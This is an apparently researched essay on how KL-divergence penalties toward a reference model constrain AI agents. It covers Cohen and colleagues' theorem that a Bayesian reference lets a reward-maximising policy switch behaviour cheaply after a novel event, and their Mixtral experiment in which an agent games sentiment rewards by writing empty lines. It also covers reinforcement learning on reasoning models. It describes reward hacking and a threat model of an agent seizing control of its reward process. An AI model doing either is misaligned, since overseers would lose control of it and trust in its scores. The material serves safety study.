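KL divergence can behave like this because, unlike ordinary distance, it doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Under that rule, if two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are at most two miles apart.

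This matters for imitation because of the direction of the divergence. Training on demonstrations makes D(trusted‖base) small, and the penalty on the agent limits D(agent‖base), but neither controls D(agent‖trusted), which is the divergence the designers care about.

The coin example shows that the gap can exist, but not which forbidden acts it could allow an agent to take. That depends on how a careful imitator distributes its spare probability.

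### What a Bayesian mixture charges

A Bayesian imitator starts with hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves. Each hypothesis gives a probability to every possible next action and has a weight that represents how plausible the hypothesis is. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions. After each observed action, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

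Let x be a whole sequence of future actions, let νᵢ(x) be the probability that hypothesis i gives it, and let wᵢ be that hypothesis's current weight. The mixture gives x a probability of

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ νᵢ(x).

No term in this sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least as large as any single term. Suppose the agent behaves exactly as one hypothesis, with weight w, predicts. Then the agent's probability for any sequence is at most 1/w times the mixture's, and the logarithm of the ratio never exceeds ln(1/w). KL divergence is an average of that logarithm, so

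D(P‖ξ) ≤ ln(1/w).

This bound doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. Suppose a new button appears on a control panel. The reference assigns a weight of 0.999 to the hypothesis that the operators press it with a probability of one half at each step, and 0.001 to the hypothesis that they press it at every step. An agent that presses it at every step incurs the following penalties.

| Presses in a row | Penalty if every press has probability one half (nats) | Penalty under the mixture (nats) |
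|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 6.9 |

Under the mixture, the agent's total penalty rises to about ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, and then barely grows, because the mixture updates on the agent's presses as though the operators had made them. After ten presses the "every time" hypothesis has about half the weight, and after twenty it has 99.9 per cent, so by then the reference assigns a probability close to 1 to another press.

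The low penalty depends on the reference treating the agent's own actions as evidence. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) proposes a Bayesian mixture that updates its beliefs only on what the world does, not on the agent's actions. The paper is about building agents rather than penalising them, but if a reference followed the same rule, the weights in the example would not change and the penalty for 1,000 presses would be 692 nats.

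### Weight and description length

The bound is only useful if we know the hypothesis's weight. Cohen and colleagues take their weights from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the predictions that any computer program could make. A program that is n bits long gets a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simple hypotheses start with more weight than complicated ones. The Kolmogorov complexity of a job, written K, is the length of the shortest program that does it.

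Each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its weight and adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the largest possible penalty. A hypothesis that takes 30 more bits to describe than the one that explains the humans has about a billionth of the weight, so the penalty for behaving as the longer hypothesis predicts is at most about 20.8 nats.

| Extra length of description | Largest possible penalty (nats) | Extra reward that offsets it, β = 0.1 | The same, β = 0.01 |
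|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 6.9 | 0.69 | 0.069 |
| 30 bits | 20.8 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 100 bits | 69.3 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 8,000 bits (1,000 bytes) | 5,545 | 555 | 55 |

This penalty applies once, but the behaviour may keep producing reward. An agent that gains an extra 0.01 of reward at every step offsets the 2.1 in the second row after about 210 steps. It offsets even the 555 in the last row after about 55,500 steps, which is not many for a system that runs continuously.

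### Imitate until something new happens

The main theorem in the paper concerns an agent that behaves like a human for as long as circumstances are familiar. Trusted humans take the first actions in a long history, and the reference is the Solomonoff mixture after it has seen those actions. The agent has a utility function U, for example the sum of its rewards. E is an event that has never happened before, which could be as odd as the first time that the next action is likely to send an e-mail to the White House. The number v is any target below the best expected utility available to the agent. Cohen and colleagues prove that once E happens, some policy has an expected utility above v and a divergence from the reference of at most

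Δ · ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(history)) + d.

Here ξ(history) is the probability the mixture assigned to everything that has happened so far. The constant d is the length of the code that joins the parts together, which consists of a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The bound covers the rest of the agent's life, whatever the agent observes.

For any program that predicts the humans, there is a longer program that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts the actions of a policy that maximises U. The longer program needs at most Δ extra bits, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. Because the two programs make identical predictions until E happens, the ratio of their weights stays the same until then. Every program in the mixture has a counterpart of this kind, so the counterparts together have at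 least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E happens, and all of them predict the U-maximising policy from then on. By the inequality for mixtures, the divergence penalty for following that policy after E is therefore at most Δ bits.

The bound has no term for the humans' good conduct. Even if they would never do what the maximising policy does, their record contains no examples of how they behave after E, so it is consistent with a program that predicts a sudden change at that moment.

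The agent also doesn't have to start in an unprecedented situation. The divergence of a sequence is the sum of the expected divergences of its parts, so an agent that copies the reference exactly until E occurs incurs no penalty while it waits and can use all of its permitted divergence afterwards.

The theorem guarantees a high-scoring policy, but Cohen and colleagues need further assumptions to conclude that the policy would be harmful. They assume that the agent acts in the real world, that it could get the highest possible reward by taking control of the process that issues its rewards, that nothing safer would keep its reward near the maximum permanently, and that it is clever enough to see this. They call the setting fairly plausible and cite earlier theoretical work on why agents that maximise reward would seek control over threats to their reward. A reader who thinks that a well-designed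 reward allows many harmless ways to score highly can accept the theorem but reject the conclusion about harm.

The 2024 version of the paper divides Δ by log 2 in its printed bound, whereas the proof leads to Δ multiplied by ln 2 when the divergence is in nats. If "log" means the natural logarithm, the printed bound is still true but about twice as large as necessary. For 30 bits it gives 43.3 nats instead of 20.8. If the logarithms are base 2, log 2 is 1 and the bound is Δ bits, which equals Δ ln 2 nats.

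### Why more data hardly helps

More demonstrations make the mixture a better predictor of the humans in familiar situations. They don't reduce the weight of a program that predicts ordinary human behaviour until E and something else afterwards, unless E happens during the demonstrations. More data can, however, leave fewer simple events that haven't yet happened. After a long record, any event that is still new takes more bits to describe, so K(E) rises and the agent needs a larger allowance.

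Cohen and colleagues prove that this increase is extremely slow. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the logarithm. Their proof uses a trivial kind of new event, the clock reaching step T for the first time. Describing that event takes about as many bits as describing the number T, and however long the record already is, some larger numbers have very short descriptions.

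Some of those numbers are useless to the agent, such as ten to the power of a trillion, which is easy to describe but is more steps than any machine will run. A weaker argument covers more realistic lifetimes. A new power of two always arrives before the record has doubled in length. After a million steps the next is 2²⁰, and after a trillion it is 2⁴⁰. Describing the exponent 40 instead of 20 takes between one and two extra bits in a standard code, so making the record a million times longer raises this part of the penalty by only about one nat.

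The term K(v · ξ(history)) could grow faster. The maximising policy needs this number to check whether its search has found a good enough plan. If the mixture gave the whole history a probability of about one in 2 to the power of a billion, writing that exponent would take about 40 bits in a standard code, or 28 nats. Ten times as much history would add around 2.5 nats. Cohen and colleagues remark that any simple pattern in the reference's predictions would shorten the description, and that v can be adjusted to make the product a simple number. Another construction might avoid most of the added length by running the search for an enormous but easily described number of steps. The growth is at worst roughly logarithmic either way, so collecting more demonstrations is a poor way to make a loose limit safe.

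Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe the same effect in predictions about the world. Under a Solomonoff prior, confidence that every future reward will be non-negative can grow more slowly than any computable function, even if every reward so far has been non-negative. Confidence about the near future usually becomes high much sooner. This fits the theorem, because the programs that keep confidence low are those that predict a change at an easily described moment, and most moments are not easy to describe.

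### How much the ideal case tells us

No real reference is a Solomonoff mixture, because computing one would take infinite time. Cohen and colleagues call this the main limitation of their negative results. They argue that the mixture represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so if a penalty fails there, we should expect trouble as real systems become more careful and open-minded. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher, that neural networks generalise well because they too favour short programs. Ebtekar and Cohen cite several more recent papers on this preference for simplicity.

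But neural references can also err in the opposite direction, as the networks that imitated robot experts did. A language model trained on a huge variety of text may be closer to the open-minded ideal than a small network trained on 25 demonstrations of one task, but this is a guess, and the theorem neither proves nor disproves it.

The size of the constant matters too. A limit of 20 nats is about 29 bits, or less than four bytes of program. A program that short is very unlikely to describe a utility function, a triggering event and a general planner, at least in any ordinary programming language. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a fully reward-maximising policy to stay within a limit of this size. If the planner took 1,000 bytes, its penalty could be as high as 5,545 nats.

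Whether that protects anyone depends on how the designers set the limit. Over a million actions, a rule that allows 0.01 nats per action permits 10,000 nats, enough for the 1,000-byte planner. Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to consider the total divergence over a lifetime or an episode instead of the average per token. Language models usually begin each conversation with a fresh context, and the reference's weights don't change during the conversation, so an agent that misbehaves in many separate conversations would incur the initial penalty in each one.

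### The same inequality for world states

Cohen and colleagues prove their results for actions. The mixture inequality should also apply to an outcome-level penalty whose reference is a Bayesian model of world states, although this is an inference from the algebra, not a result in their paper.

Suppose the reference predicts how a city's electricity grid would behave without the agent. One hypothesis is that the grid runs as usual until the first day on which solar panels supply more than half the power, then goes dark permanently. If this hypothesis takes 30 more bits to describe than the ordinary one, its weight stays at about a billionth of the ordinary one's until such a day arrives. If an agent permanently shuts down the grid on that day, it incurs an outcome-level penalty of at most about 20.8 nats, whether the penalty covers a month of darkness or a century.

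If a hypothesis with weight w in the mixture gives every sequence of world states the same probability as the agent's behaviour does, then the mixture gives each sequence at least w times that probability, so the divergence is at most ln(1/w). The bound also holds if the penalty uses an occupancy measure, because averaging both distributions over time still leaves the mixture's probability for each state at least w times the agent's.

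A preference for short descriptions could also result in a smaller penalty for a crude disaster than for an intricate benefit, which is the opposite of what designers want from an impact penalty. "The city is dark" takes very few bits to state. A reorganisation of the grid that keeps every hospital running and cuts everybody's bills may take thousands, if the model has no short way to describe it.

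The inference depends on how broad the collection of hypotheses is. If the reference includes only simulators that obey the known physics of power lines and generators, it may contain no hypothesis in which the city goes dark for no reason. The inequality would still be true, but there would be no suitable hypothesis to apply it to. The agent might then face a very large penalty, or an infinite one if all the simulators assign the outcome zero probability.

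Ebtekar and Cohen's work gives the inference some support, but only indirectly, because their mixture is over environments instead of human policies. It predicts what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after each action. They call a moment novel if a short program scanning the history could stop there for the first time. At such moments, they explain, the future becomes ambiguous under the universal prior. Their agent's model of the world allows for a very large loss that has never occurred, so after a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel scheme and much to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor when its predicted value falls below a threshold.

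Giving weight to drastic change makes Ebtekar and Cohen's agent more cautious, because the agent counts that hypothesis as a danger to avoid. In a divergence penalty, the same weight reduces the penalty for drastic change, because the hypothesis is part of the reference model's account of what might normally happen.

### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real language model, the base version of Mistral's open model Mixtral-8x7B. In a simulated conversation, the agent wrote a teacher's lines and Mixtral wrote a student's. After each of the student's replies, a small language model trained to detect sentiment gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, with more for cheerful replies. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference for the teacher's lines, so the penalty applied to the agent's choice of words.

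They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a coefficient that worked, because either the agent found a strategy that earned enough reward to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty was so high that the agent never learned anything. They therefore gave the agent a total allowance of KL divergence for each episode. At every token, the agent's network set how much of the remaining allowance to use, and the program mixed the network's distribution with Mixtral's in the proportion that used that amount. The allowance rose from zero to its final value over the first half of training.

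Three of the seven runs had a total allowance of 20 nats, and the other four had 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

The 20-nat agents learned to write empty lines. An empty line from the teacher tends to produce an empty line from the student, which the sentiment model scores as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty lines use very few tokens, so many of these rewards fit into one episode. The first few empty lines used a large part of the agents' divergence allowance, but later ones added very little divergence because Mixtral had begun to predict more silence. The agents also switched from double to single spacing, which used some of the allowance only once and made room for more exchanges. The 10-nat agents' allowance was too small for the change of spacing or for reliable silence, but they used nearly all of it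 to move in that direction and had moderate success.

The researchers then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total divergence allowance. Empty lines were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence from Mixtral per token fell by half. A longer conversation leaves more time after the switch to silence, when continuing the pattern adds almost no divergence.

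The researchers compared the quality of the conversations by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to judge pairs of transcripts. The margins of error were about 2 to 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judge's choice for "better" | Judge's choice for "more complex or unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against a 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| Mixtral against a 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
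| A 10-nat agent against a 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

### What the silence is evidence for

The experiment gives good evidence that an agent can make a lasting change in its behaviour by incurring a small penalty at the start. The table of button presses shows the same mechanism, but here it appeared in a large pretrained model that nobody had designed as a Bayesian mixture. The effect of longer episodes also supports this, because silence would have been harder to keep up if the agent had incurred the penalty again at every token.

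The experiment didn't test other parts of the theory. The agents changed their behaviour without waiting for an unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that silence is simple in its own right, so the experiment can't confirm that behaviour becomes simple to describe because it maximises reward. A silent teacher is also a much less serious failure than the loss of human control that the theorem is meant to warn about. The researchers say that both Mixtral and their training method are too weak to show the full failure.

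An allowance of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain only if its reference probability is at least 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even that share of the conversations collected for training would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". They conclude that the agent's divergence from the source of the data is probably above 10 nats, although its divergence from Mixtral is not. This conclusion rests on a guess, because they had no direct evidence about how often real teachers fall silent.

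The guess is also less decisive than it seems, because the 10-nat agents were only moderately successful at staying silent. If an agent falls into repeated silence in half of its episodes and real teachers do so in one conversation in a million, its silence adds only 6.2 nats of divergence from real teachers. Silence alone would exceed 10 nats only if real teachers did this in fewer than about one conversation in two billion. For an always-silent agent with a 20-nat allowance, the threshold is one in 485 million. Web pages contain plenty of damaged transcripts and empty template fields, so it isn't obvious that silent teachers are that rare in Mixtral's training text.

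If silence is that common in the training text, Mixtral predicted its data well, and the problem is the choice of reference. The designers wanted a reference that behaves like a good teacher, but Mixtral models everything on the internet that looks like a dialogue, so a more accurate model of the same text wouldn't help.

Even if Mixtral does overrate silence, the reason may not be caution in new situations. The small networks that LeBrun and colleagues tested gave too much probability to garbled text, and they aren't careful Bayesian reasoners either. A search for high reward will tend to find the useful errors in any imperfect model, much as a search for tiny changes to a photograph can find one that fools an image classifier. To separate these explanations, a test would need to use a source whose true probabilities are known and compare a familiar setting with a new one.

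The set-up probably helped the agents as well. Mixtral wrote the student's lines at a temperature of 0.05, so it chose its most likely token almost every time. A student with more varied replies might have broken the silence more often and forced the agent to incur the divergence penalty again.

### Later evidence

Experiments on ordinary language-model training show that a stricter penalty can still be useful. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports on training with a learned reward that stood in for human preferences. Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the score on that reward but raised the win rate of the model's answers. This result is consistent with Cohen and colleagues, who argue that a penalty has to be fairly tight to work and whose 10-nat agents did better than their 20-nat agents. It is evidence against a stronger reading of their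 paper, that penalties of this kind are useless.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a case in which a stronger penalty made things worse. It studies models trained against an automatic checker that accepts right answers but also some that merely trick it. The penalty pulls the trained model towards the base policy's mix of these two kinds of accepted answers. In one setting, training without the penalty had reduced the share of trick answers below the base policy's. Raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3 removed that improvement, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent. The paper concludes that the penalty helps only if the base policy's mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. Like the silent teacher, this is a failure at the level of actions, and it happens because the reference already contains the unwanted behaviour.

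*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports a similar shortcut, in which a model sometimes left the reasoning part of its response blank and gave only an answer, as the format rules allowed. When the researchers added a reward for length, some responses gained extra tags with no meaningful reasoning in them. This is only loosely comparable to the silent teacher, because it shows that training finds empty responses easily, not how much they diverge from the reference model. In the same project, training tended to collapse without a KL penalty, and a coefficient as small as 0.0001 prevented this. At that coefficient, one unit of reward offsets 10,000 nats of divergence, so the penalty can stabilize training while ruling out almost no behaviour.

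Cohen and colleagues state in their abstract that all current cutting-edge language models are trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive base policy. That is no longer accurate, since some recent training runs have dropped the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples. The argument about the Bayesian reference doesn't apply to these models.

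Cohen and colleagues would change the reference rather than replace KL divergence with another measure. They prove that total variation distance would do worse, even with a perfect imitation of the trusted policy. As the reference, they would use the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which requests help when it is uncertain. They concede that any penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could also limit how far an agent surpasses people. For example, a faithful imitation of past mathematicians would rarely produce a proof by a route that nobody has tried.

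## Does a low reference probability stop language models from finding new solutions?

The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale when language models are trained on mathematics problems, because the base policy gives some correct solutions a very low probability. The trained model may fail to use such a solution either because the divergence penalty outweighs the reward for a right answer, or because the model never writes the solution during training, so the solution is never rewarded and never becomes more likely. Both obstacles concern actions, since the solution is the text that the model writes.

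### Penalty and sampling

The number of attempts needed to find a correct solution grows in proportion to its rarity, but the penalty for making that solution certain grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. At a probability of one in a million, the penalty is 13.8β, compared with a reward of 1 for a right answer. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in NVIDIA's report *Scaling Up RL*, used β = 0.0001, which makes the penalty 0.0014. But at the same probability, 8,192 samples from the base policy would have only a 0.8 per cent chance of containing a correct solution.

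| Probability of a correct solution under the base policy | Penalty for always giving one, β = 0.001 | The same, β = 0.1 | Chance that 16 samples include one | Chance that 8,192 samples include one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 0.002 | 0.23 | 81% | practically 100% |
| One in a thousand | 0.007 | 0.69 | 1.6% | 99.97% |
| One in a million | 0.014 | 1.38 | 0.0016% | 0.8% |
| One in a billion | 0.021 | 2.07 | 0.0000016% | 0.0008% |

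The penalty matters at larger coefficients. With a reward of 1, the optimal agent solves the one-in-a-million problem more than half the time only if β is below about 0.072. At β = 0.1, it solves the problem about 2 per cent of the time, and longer training would not raise that rate.

GRPO, the training method that the NVIDIA researchers adapted, can't directly reinforce a solution that the model never samples. For each problem, the model writes a group of 16 answers. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only one answer is right, its score is nearly 4, so a rare success has a large effect on training. If all 16 are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so the researchers discarded such groups.

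*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. If each of 20 steps has an even chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about one in a million. Taking more samples helps, but *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) concludes that finding the rarest correct solutions would take prohibitively many.

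The table assumes that the probability stays fixed until the first success, but training on easier problems changes the weights that the model uses for harder ones. If this training raised the chance of getting each of the 20 steps right from 50 to 95 per cent, the chance of a complete solution would rise from one in a million to 36 per cent, even if the model had never solved that problem.

### Questions solved at least once

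Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured which questions language models can answer before and after reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. A softmax gives every answer some probability, so they tested what a model can reach in practice. They defined its empirical support as the questions it answers correctly at least once in a fixed number of samples. A model may still be able to answer a question outside this set, because even after 8,192 failures the 95 per cent upper limit on its success probability is about 1 in 2,700.

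The eight researchers compared eight trained models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with the models they were trained from. Most mathematics comparisons used 4,096 or 8,192 samples per question, and most others used 1,024 or 2,048, but the OLMo comparison used 256. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL, the long NVIDIA training project that *Scaling Up RL* describes.

| Trained model | Both solved | Gained by training | Lost in training | Neither solved |
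|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B (visual mathematics) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

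Every model lost more questions than it gained. Sampling is random, so some questions would move in or out of the empirical support even if training had changed nothing. Chance could easily explain 16 gained and 23 lost, or 3 gained and 4 lost, but not plausibly 48 gained and 175 lost.

The raw counts also make the gains look worse than they are. ProRL-1.5B-v2's starting model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, leaving only 841 for training to add. After training, the model solved 5.7 per cent of those 841 but no longer solved 6.8 per cent of the questions it had solved before. Of the 841, 332 come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that reasoning practice is unlikely to help with.

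Some of the lost successes may have been lucky guesses. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their checks cover only the final answer. They also found that ProRL's final answers were much less varied than the starting model's. With fewer distinct guesses, a model can miss such questions even if it is no less skilled.

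On many tasks, training mainly made the model more reliable. In hard graph-colouring puzzles, where linked points must have different colours, the starting model succeeded on 12 per cent of single attempts and ProRL on 96 per cent, but both solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts at each. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL succeeded on 28 per cent of single attempts and the starting model on 4 per cent. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, however, the starting model solved 40 per cent and ProRL only 30 per cent.

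### Does the penalty cause the losses?

A penalty for departing from the base policy might explain why a model learns to answer few new questions, but it doesn't explain well why a model would lose the ability to answer questions that the base policy could. Wu and colleagues prove that with a right-or-wrong reward and a fixed reference, the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the reference's probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which is at least 1, so its chance of success in any number of attempts can't fall below the reference's.

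Suppose the base policy gives one correct solution, A, a probability of 10 per cent and another, B, 0.1 per cent, with the rest going to wrong answers. With a small β, the optimal agent produces A about 99 per cent of the time and B about 1 per cent. This makes B about ten times more likely than before, though still a hundred times less likely than A.

In practice, training can make rare solutions even rarer. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a single update, correct answers missing from a batch can lose probability to those in it when the batch's rewards are mostly positive. At the start, A appears in 81 per cent of groups of 16 and B in 1.6 per cent, so A gains far more often, and each gain tends to make B rarer. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training without a KL penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

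In principle, then, a penalty should help to preserve B, but at the coefficients in current use it provides almost no incentive to do so. The divergence is 2.303 nats if the model always gives A, and 2.293 if it gives the best mixture of A and B. At β = 0.0001, this difference changes the penalty by about one millionth of the reward for a right answer, which the randomness of sampling would easily outweigh. A weak KL penalty therefore does little to block a rare solution or to preserve one.

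Wu and colleagues ran another comparison that bears on the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one data set in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce supplied solutions, and by DAPO, a modified version of GRPO. With 256 samples per question, DAPO lost more questions than it gained on four of six problem sets, while supervised fine-tuning did so on none. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, DAPO gained 25 questions and lost 61, while supervised fine-tuning gained 49 and lost 25. On the Minerva set, DAPO had a higher success rate than supervised fine-tuning with one attempt (40.8 per cent against 36.0) but a lower one with 256 (55.2 against 66.9).

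This result doesn't show what a KL penalty does, because Wu and colleagues don't say whether their DAPO runs included one. They may well have left it out, since *Scaling Up RL* lists the original DAPO paper among several that argue for removing the penalty. If they did, the penalty didn't cause the narrowing. The comparison does fit the sampling explanation, because supervised fine-tuning supplies solutions that the model would otherwise have to find.

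The NVIDIA researchers compared training without the penalty (β = 0) and with it (β = 0.0001). Without it, the model's next-token predictions became much less varied early in training, and the penalty reduced this loss of variety. But more varied tokens don't necessarily lead to more varied solutions. Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's average entropy per token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Neither project trained the same model at several penalty strengths and counted the questions it became able or unable to solve.

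### Where the other solutions disappear

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) looked for the point at which a model stops producing alternative solutions. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, because a program can list every valid solution. They grouped the solutions by their first number and operator. For example, with the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one group starts with "4 ×".

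A model with 3 billion parameters trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, became more accurate but found fewer of the valid solutions. Between steps 50 and 275, its success rate in one attempt rose from 5.1 to 28.5 per cent, while the share of valid solutions it found in 320 attempts per puzzle fell from 33.7 to 11.1 per cent. A public series of models trained with GRPO showed the same pattern.

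Zhou and Li measured how likely the PPO-trained model was to write 1,530 valid solutions that a program had constructed, to find which tokens had lost probability. From step 25 to step 275, the log-probability of tokens up to the first operator fell by an average of 4.50 nats per token, a factor of about 90 in probability, while that of later tokens fell by only 0.28 nats per token, a factor of 1.3.

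The model could still finish many of the solutions it no longer started. When Zhou and Li supplied an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", the rate at which the step-275 model completed a solution from the chosen group rose from 1.8 to 21.2 per cent. They also tested 28 groups that the model had found at step 50 but never produced in 320 attempts at step 275. Given the opening, it completed 53 per cent of them.

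Zhou and Li explain the loss by how often the model tries each opening. Training reinforces only what the model samples, so an opening that does slightly worse than average at first becomes rarer and has fewer chances to earn a reward. A penalty for starting differently would usually have a small effect by comparison. If the base policy chooses an opening once in a hundred times, always choosing it adds 4.6 nats of divergence, which reduces the reward by 0.0046 at β = 0.001. The penalty's smaller role is an inference, because their main experiments compare training stages and methods, not penalty strengths.

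A model fine-tuned on lists of valid solutions found 71 per cent of the solutions in the test puzzles and succeeded on a single attempt 33 per cent of the time. The late GRPO model found 27 per cent of the solutions and succeeded on a single attempt 43 per cent of the time. Showing the fine-tuned model more solutions per training puzzle raised the share it found, from 47 per cent with one solution to 77 per cent with eight.

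A model can lose variety without solving fewer problems. On six sets of ordinary mathematics problems, reinforcement learning reduced the entropy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's first calculation by 30 per cent, but the model's success rate with 64 attempts stayed at about 76 per cent. The open model OLMo-3 improved from 78 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 83 per cent after reinforcement learning, and its first calculations remained almost as varied. OLMo is one of the projects that have dropped the KL penalty, so if OLMo-3 was trained without one, preserving variety doesn't require it.

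### Relaxing the penalty where the reference is unsure

In one small experiment, the penalty itself does seem to have held a model back. For *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, researchers trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit addition. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model tended to treat the longer number as if it had fewer digits. Under the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often fell back to its starting level, which the researchers attribute to the penalty.

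Their remedy multiplies the penalty at each token by

( (Hmax − H) / Hmax )ᵏ.

H is the entropy of the base policy's prediction for that token, Hmax is the largest entropy possible with that vocabulary, and k is an exponent the designers choose. The weight is 1 when the base policy gives one token all the probability and 0 when it gives every token the same probability. With this change, the model learned eight-digit addition markedly better than with the ordinary penalty, and the benefit held over a wide range of exponents.

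The method works only if the base policy spreads out its predictions where it lacks evidence. Suppose there are 16 possible symbols and k is 10. The table shows the penalty for raising the right symbol's probability to 1 when the base policy gives probability only to that symbol and one wrong one.

| Base policy's probability for the right symbol | Ordinary penalty (nats) | Weight | Weighted penalty (nats) |
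|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1 per cent | 4.6 | 0.82 | 3.8 |

The weighting removes almost all of a small penalty but leaves most of a large one in place. A base policy that is confidently wrong therefore hinders the search for new solutions nearly as much as it did without the weighting.

In the addition task, the base policy happened to be less certain at the critical tokens than elsewhere. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.33 for a model trained on numbers of up to three digits and 0.13 for one trained on up to seven. By contrast, the robot controllers that Rudner and colleagues studied made their narrowest predictions in situations that no demonstration covered. The addition researchers say a better weight would also reflect uncertainty about the model itself, for instance by averaging over many models that fit the training data. They had only one fixed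 model, so they used its entropy as an approximation.

### Moving the reference during training

ProRL keeps the ordinary penalty but changes the reference. When scores on test problems fell or stopped improving, the researchers replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model in training and restarted the optimiser, the part of the program that computes the updates. They explain that the penalty can otherwise come to dominate the updates, so the model changes less and less.

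If the reference is reset to the trained model after each stage, and training reaches the optimum every time, then n stages with coefficient β produce the same agent as a single stage with coefficient β/n and the original reference. At β = 0.1, the optimal agent gives the one-in-a-million solution about 2 per cent of the time after one stage and 99.8 per cent after two. The penalty also no longer limits how far the model ends up from the original base policy, because it applies only to divergence from the previous stage's model.

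*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested this schedule in practice, reducing the coefficient to β/n at stage n, with a learned reward that stood in for human preferences. The schedule did better than a fixed β but not as well as resets. The paper suggests that a reset keeps the model close to answers for which the learned reward had already proved reliable.

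According to the formula, resetting the reference should have little effect in ProRL, because at β = 0.0001 the original reference should hardly restrict the optimal agent. The resets may have helped because they also restarted the optimiser. The researchers also added training data, changed the reward and took more samples at some stages, so their results don't isolate the effect of resetting the reference.

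ProRL found solutions that its starting model couldn't find with the same number of samples. On colouring puzzles with 20 points, the starting model almost never succeeded in one attempt, while ProRL succeeded 88 per cent of the time. With 4,096 attempts, the starting model solved 90 per cent of the puzzles and ProRL solved all of them. On another puzzle, BoxNet, ProRL solved 49 per cent and the starting model 35 per cent after 16,384 attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the starting model may have got individual steps right but rarely combined them into a complete solution, and that training made it better at combining them. Better formatting may also have helped, although they corrected many of the starting model's formatting errors before scoring.

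*Scaling Up RL* reports that the success rate on single attempts rose by an average of 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. These gains don't measure how many problems the model became able to solve. Some of the gain in puzzles came from learning to put answers between the required tags.

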